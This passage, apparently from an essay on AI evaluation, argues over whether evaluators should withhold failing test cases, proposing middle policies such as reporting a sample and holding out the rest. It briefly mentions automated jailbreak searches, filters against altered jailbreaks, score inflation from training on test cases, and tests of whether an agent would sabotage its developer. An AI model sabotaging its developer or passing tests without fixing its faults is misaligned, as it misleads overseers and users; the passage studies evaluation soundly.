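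In the system card for its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a more systematic process of reproducing reported jailbreaks, mitigating them and testing for them again. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. An automated search can supply new cases after every repair, so a developer doesn't have to rely on old ones. But it may keep finding the kinds of attack its designers expected, and outsiders still need their own test to check the developer's claim.

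### Should evaluators withhold failure cases?

Some evaluators keep failure cases from developers because they don't want to spoil a good test. The argument for doing this runs as follows:

1. A developer that receives the failing cases can train on them, deliberately or by accident.
2. The model may then pass those cases even though the cause of the failure remains.
3. Scores on the test will then make the model look safer than it is.
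4. The public, customers and governments rely on those scores.
5. Evaluators can't easily replace the cases.
6. Evaluators should therefore withhold the failing cases and report only the scores.

A developer can train on the reported cases, but this may leave the cause of the failure in place. In the Adversarial NLI experiments, training on one round of difficult examples helped BERT much more on that round than on the next. This does not always happen, since Peng and colleagues' filter also blocked most of the altered jailbreaks it had not seen.

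Inflated scores are a problem only if the evaluator uses the reported cases again. If she reported half of her cases and held out the rest, she can still measure the repair with the held-out half. People outside the developer rely on scores, but users also rely on engineers to fix the model, and engineers can do little with a score alone. Withholding all the cases to protect the test could leave the allergy chatbot giving about 1,000 dangerous answers a week.

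Some test cases are much harder to replace than others. Anyone with a cookbook can write more allergy questions, and a language model can help. A realistic test of whether an agent would sabotage its developer may take specialists months to build. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for hard-to-replace tests that governments use to decide whether a model is safe, and weakest for easy-to-replace tests of common failures.

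The argument for secrecy also leaves out that outsiders cannot find faulty cases if they cannot see them. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in more than half of the difficult programming problems they audited, which they could do only because they had the problems and the tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts any organization that hides some or all of its evaluation method as a private evaluator, and its title refers to the "risks" of evaluation by such organizations. A developer that receives only a bad score from one of them may reasonably suspect that the test is wrong.

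Evaluators don't have to choose between publishing everything and revealing nothing. Three intermediate policies keep much of the value of both.

| Policy | What the contributor would do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the class but not the cases | Tell the developer that the chatbot overlooks allergens that a dish's name doesn't mention | The developer has to write its own examples, so all her questions remain usable | Engineers may misunderstand the class or fail to reproduce the problem |
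| Report a sample | Send the failures from 200 questions and hold out the other 200 | Engineers can reproduce the failure, and she can test the repair | Repeated retests gradually wear out the held-out half |
| Release the cases after replacing them | Write 200 new questions, then give the developer all the old ones | The developer and the public can eventually check the whole test | She has to keep writing questions of similar difficulty |

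Reporting only the class of failure makes sense when specific examples would help an attacker, but the developer may still need one working example to confirm the problem. The contributor could describe the class first and send examples only if the engineers can't reproduce the failure. This keeps more of her test private but takes longer.

For most failures, sharing a sample of the cases is the best choice. It gives engineers real transcripts, and the contributor can decide how many cases to hold back based on how large an improvement she wants to detect. She should also tell the developer that held-out cases exist, because a developer that expects a test on unseen questions has more reason to repair the whole class of failures.

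Releasing old cases works well for a test that runs regularly. If the contributor retests the chatbot three times a year with 200 new questions each time, she needs 600 a year. She can check that each new set is as difficult as the last by running the same old version of the chatbot on both. The developer can then add the released questions to its regression suite. It doesn't matter that the model has seen them, because they are used there to check whether an old failure has returned.

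If a failure could kill someone soon, the evaluator should send the developer every test case that might help and build a new test afterwards. The contributor can write another 200 allergy questions in a few days, but if she withholds the old ones, a user may eat the wrong dish and suffer irreversible harm.
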